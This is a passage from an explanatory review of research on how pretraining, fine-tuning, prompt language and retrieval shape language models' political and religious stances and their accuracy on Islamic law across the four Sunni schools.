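where N is the number of options and W is how far, on average, the answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The pretrained model davinci matched liberals and conservatives almost equally, at 0.774 and 0.773. The post-trained text-davinci-003 matched liberals better, at 0.721 against 0.683, but it matched both groups less well than davinci did.

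The match was worse partly because text-davinci-003 often put nearly all its probability on one answer, such as giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Similar post-training could turn a 60% preference for one ruling on the funeral prayer into near certainty, even if the pretraining text was fairly balanced. But OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later pretrained model than davinci, so post-training wasn't the only difference between them. Some mismatches also appeared in models without post-training. For example, Latter-day Saints were among the groups that all nine models represented poorly, with or without post-training.

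Olmo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers published the data and a saved copy of the model for each training stage. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in its main pretraining corpus and by 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning examples. The model's political stances kept the same direction at every stage and changed only in strength. The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the model rose from 0.91–0.92 before post-training to 0.96 after fine-tuning, but the comparison covered only eight policy issues, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

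The study can't establish that pretraining sets the direction of a model's opinions and post-training sets their strength, because the data at both stages are skewed in the same direction. It shows that a small fine-tuning set can be much more lopsided than the pretraining corpus, but nobody seems to have counted the religious content of such a set. This would be far easier than counting it in a corpus, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples take up about 3 gigabytes and its main pretraining corpus about 4 terabytes.

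### Changing the fine-tuning data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models separately on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. At intervals during fine-tuning, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

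Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points. This matches the datasets, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions on immigration.

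WildChat's neutrality probably came from the OpenAI model that wrote its answers. So a model can pick up the effects of another company's post-training by imitating that company's chatbot. If that happens with advice on religion, it might explain some of the preferences that models from different companies share in the conversion study.

Bhatia and colleagues report that the next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the models' stances very little, though on climate change one method raised the supportive share by 27 points, more than Alpaca had on immigration. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets usually take the same position. When they built pairs that took opposite positions, one method raised support on immigration by 53 points. By analogy, a model's stance on Catholicism would change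 little if raters chose between equally neutral answers, but could change a lot if they consistently chose the warmer answer.

These experiments show that fine-tuning data can change a model's stance, but not how much of the difference between two finished models it explains. To estimate that, researchers can swap the fine-tuning data between pretrained models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and two sets of fine-tuning examples, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described as having a "90% survival rate" to one described as having a "10% mortality rate".

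With each model's 32 scores treated as a point in space, models with the same pretrained base were 1.18 apart on average, about 11% closer than models with different bases (1.33). Models that shared fine-tuning data were only about 4% closer than those that didn't (1.24 against 1.28). The pattern also appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that people outside the study had fine-tuned. Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning in this experiment, but neither accounted for most of the distance between models.

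"Pretraining" here includes model size and architecture as well as the corpus, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. The fine-tuning was also less able to change the models, because Itzhak and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. None of the comparisons concerned religion.

The results probably apply differently to a model's accuracy about religion and its attitude toward it. Fine-tuning sets contain few statements of Maliki law, so gaps in knowledge should mostly come from pretraining. The warmth of advice on conversion is more like the stances in *Value Drifts*, and fine-tuning may change it quickly. A swap could test this directly. In the invented example below, each number is a model's J − L for Catholicism, its average score for joining minus its average score for leaving.

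| | Fine-tuning set 1 | Fine-tuning set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model A | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Pretrained model B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Changing the fine-tuning set changes the score by 1.0, and changing the pretrained model changes it by 0.4, so most of the preference would depend on fine-tuning. If only model A combined with set 1 gave a high score, neither stage alone would explain it. The effects of the two stages can't be separated this way in the conversion study, because every company used its own pretraining and post-training.

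### The language of the question

A question resembles pages written in the same language, so translating it can change how much weight the model gives each school. A model might default to Hanafi rulings in English, where many fatwa sites have South Asian roots, and to another school's rulings in Arabic. Nobody seems to have tested this. IslamicMMLU has questions only in Arabic, and FiqhQA covers both languages, but its questions always specify the school.

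A model's defaults don't necessarily change with the language of the prompt. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* cites work by Demidova and colleagues (2024), who had models simulate debates between Christians, Muslims, Jews and Hindus. Christianity won disproportionately often whether the prompt was in English, Russian or Arabic. If the training text in each language determined the result, one might expect the Muslim side to do better in Arabic. The models may have carried over what they learned in English, or post-training may have taught them to settle such debates the same way in every language.

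Language also affects how well a model understands a question and expresses a ruling it has learned. Naous and Xu found that accuracy also fell for the most frequent names, much more steeply in Arabic than in English. This is the opposite of what we would expect if scarce text were the cause, although the web text they used for their counts did have less Arabic (about 1 billion lines) than English (3.1 billion). They examined words with several meanings, words that Arabic shares with other languages in the same script, and the way models split Arabic words into tokens. Shared words could matter for fiqh because Urdu and Persian borrow much of their legal vocabulary from Arabic. A model might learn a legal term partly from Urdu pages, where the usage is mostly Hanafi.

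The Qur'an is the clearest example of poor scores on abundant text. Abdelaal and colleagues note that it is among the most widely available Arabic texts online. Yet on their Qur'an questions, Jais-2-70B, a model built for Arabic, scored 48.1% and ALLaM-7B 43.2%. When given a chapter and verse number and asked for the verse, ALLaM was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had almost certainly trained on many copies of the verses, but it could not connect them to their numbers. A low score on fiqh in Arabic could likewise mean that the model can't use the text it has learned.

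Abdelaal and colleagues conclude that training on Arabic text is not enough for Islamic knowledge, because Arabic models trailed many general ones. Across the Qur'an, hadith and fiqh, the Arabic models Jais-2 and ALLaM averaged 63.4% and 59.5%, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o and 93.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models also differ in size, total training and post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Arabic text. The ranking also depends on the subject. Jais-2 scored higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on hadith (78% to 71%) but lower on the Qur'an (48% to 60%).

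Researchers could help explain GPT-4o's low Arabic scores on FiqhQA by asking the questions in Arabic but having the model answer in English. If its accuracy then matched its accuracy on English questions, the problem would lie in how it writes Arabic or how the judge marks its Arabic answers, not in a lack of Arabic sources.

### What happens when a model can look up the text

If missing knowledge causes an accuracy gap, supplying the text should narrow it. Fanar-Sadiq, a version of Fanar that retrieves Islamic sources while answering, scored 81.6% on IslamicMMLU, against 66.0% for Fanar. The fiqh results are much less impressive. The school scores below are labelled on the assumption that the published columns follow the order in the caption.

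| Questions | Fanar | Fanar-Sadiq | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qur'an | 56.9% | 94.4% | +37.5 |
| Hadith | 66.5% | 72.9% | +6.4 |
| Fiqh, all questions | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
| Hanafi | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 |
| Maliki | 76.9% | 79.4% | +2.5 |
| Shafi'i | 76.1% | 79.4% | +3.3 |
| Hanbali | 78.7% | 81.5% | +2.8 |
| Comparisons of schools | 71.4% | 65.7% | −5.7 |

The Qur'an questions account for four-fifths of the overall gain. Retrieval suits them because a system can look up verse 5 of a chapter and copy it. Among the hadith questions, the gain was largest on filling in a missing word, where accuracy rose from 80% to 98%. Accuracy did not improve on assigning a hadith to the right chapter of a collection.

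The schools stayed in nearly the same order on fiqh questions. Fanar scored 9.7 points lower on Hanafi questions than its average on the other three schools, and Fanar-Sadiq scored 8.2 points lower. With about 200 questions per school, this 1.5-point change could easily be due to chance. The drop on comparative questions amounts to only two of about 35 questions.

Missing text may still have caused some of the errors. The two systems may differ in more than retrieval, for instance in the underlying model or the instructions. The library may also lack the relevant rulings, or the search may fail to find them. Researchers could settle this by recording which passages the system retrieved and checking whether they contained the answer. If the model was still wrong when given the correct Maliki ruling, a shortage of Maliki text would be a poor explanation for that error. Apart from this table,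 no published trial of retrieval or further training on religious law seems to report results for each school.

### Why a working remedy doesn't identify the cause

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, report a remedy that worked suspiciously well. They continued pretraining GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on one religion's scriptures at a time, then tested how well it recognised hate speech against different groups. They measured this with F1 scores, which combine how much of the hate speech a model catches with how often the passages it flags are hate speech, up to a maximum of 100.

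| Text added | Against Muslims | Against Jews | Against Hindus | Against Buddhists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.5 | 36.3 | 34.4 |
| Qur'an | 56.3 | 58.3 | 37.5 | 36.1 |
| Hebrew Bible | 60.0 | 60.2 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Christian Bible | 61.8 | 64.4 | 41.0 | 38.9 |
| Pali canon (Buddhist) | 54.2 | 55.1 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| Vedas (Hindu) | 66.6 | 69.5 | 43.1 | 41.7 |

Extra training on each scripture improved every one of GPT-2's scores. On hate speech against Muslims, the Vedas helped about four times as much as the Qur'an, which should have helped most if the model had done badly there because it lacked Islamic text. Liu and colleagues suggest that spiritual content improves a model's handling of humanistic concerns. The extra training may instead have only changed how readily GPT-2 gave a clear answer, since a second model had to sort its replies into "hate speech", "not hate speech"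 and "unclear". Training on novels or car manuals of the same length would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

The same caution applies to fiqh. A passage that states the Maliki ruling would help a model whose training data lacked the ruling. It would also help one that learned the ruling only in another language, one that defaults to Hanafi law, and one that post-training has made too cautious to give a definite answer. Researchers can learn more by varying what they add to the same question and comparing the results.

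| Added to the question | What a large gain in Maliki accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| A reminder to follow Maliki law, with no rulings | The model had learned the ruling but didn't select it |
| A Maliki text on an unrelated topic | The model needed a cue to the school or its vocabulary |
| A passage with the ruling, when the other two additions don't help | The model couldn't recall the ruling, for whatever reason |
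| The same passage in another language | As above, and the model can use the ruling across languages |

Even the third result wouldn't show that the corpus lacked the ruling, because a model can fail to recall text it was trained on, as ALLaM did with the Qur'an.

Retrieval can also introduce an imbalance. Suppose 10% of the relevant passages in a library are Maliki, and the search returns five passages without regard to school. The chance that none of them is Maliki is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. Even a model that had learned all four schools equally well would then often answer from passages that omit the Maliki school. A live web search may be worse, since it tends to favour a few prominent sites.

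Retrieved text could change a model's attitudes as well as the rulings it gives. Mohammad and Sheikh propose testing this by giving a model the same prompt preceded by no news, neutral news, old reports of conflict, or conflict reports from the past 30 days. The difference in violent completions between recent conflict coverage and neutral news would measure the effect of the retrieved conflict coverage. In such a test, a model's treatment of Muslims could worsen from one month to the next without any change to its training.

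For religious law, a service can correct much of the imbalance by searching each school's texts separately and giving the model one passage from each. The answer to a question about an uncle's funeral could then include both rulings, even if most texts in the library support the same one.
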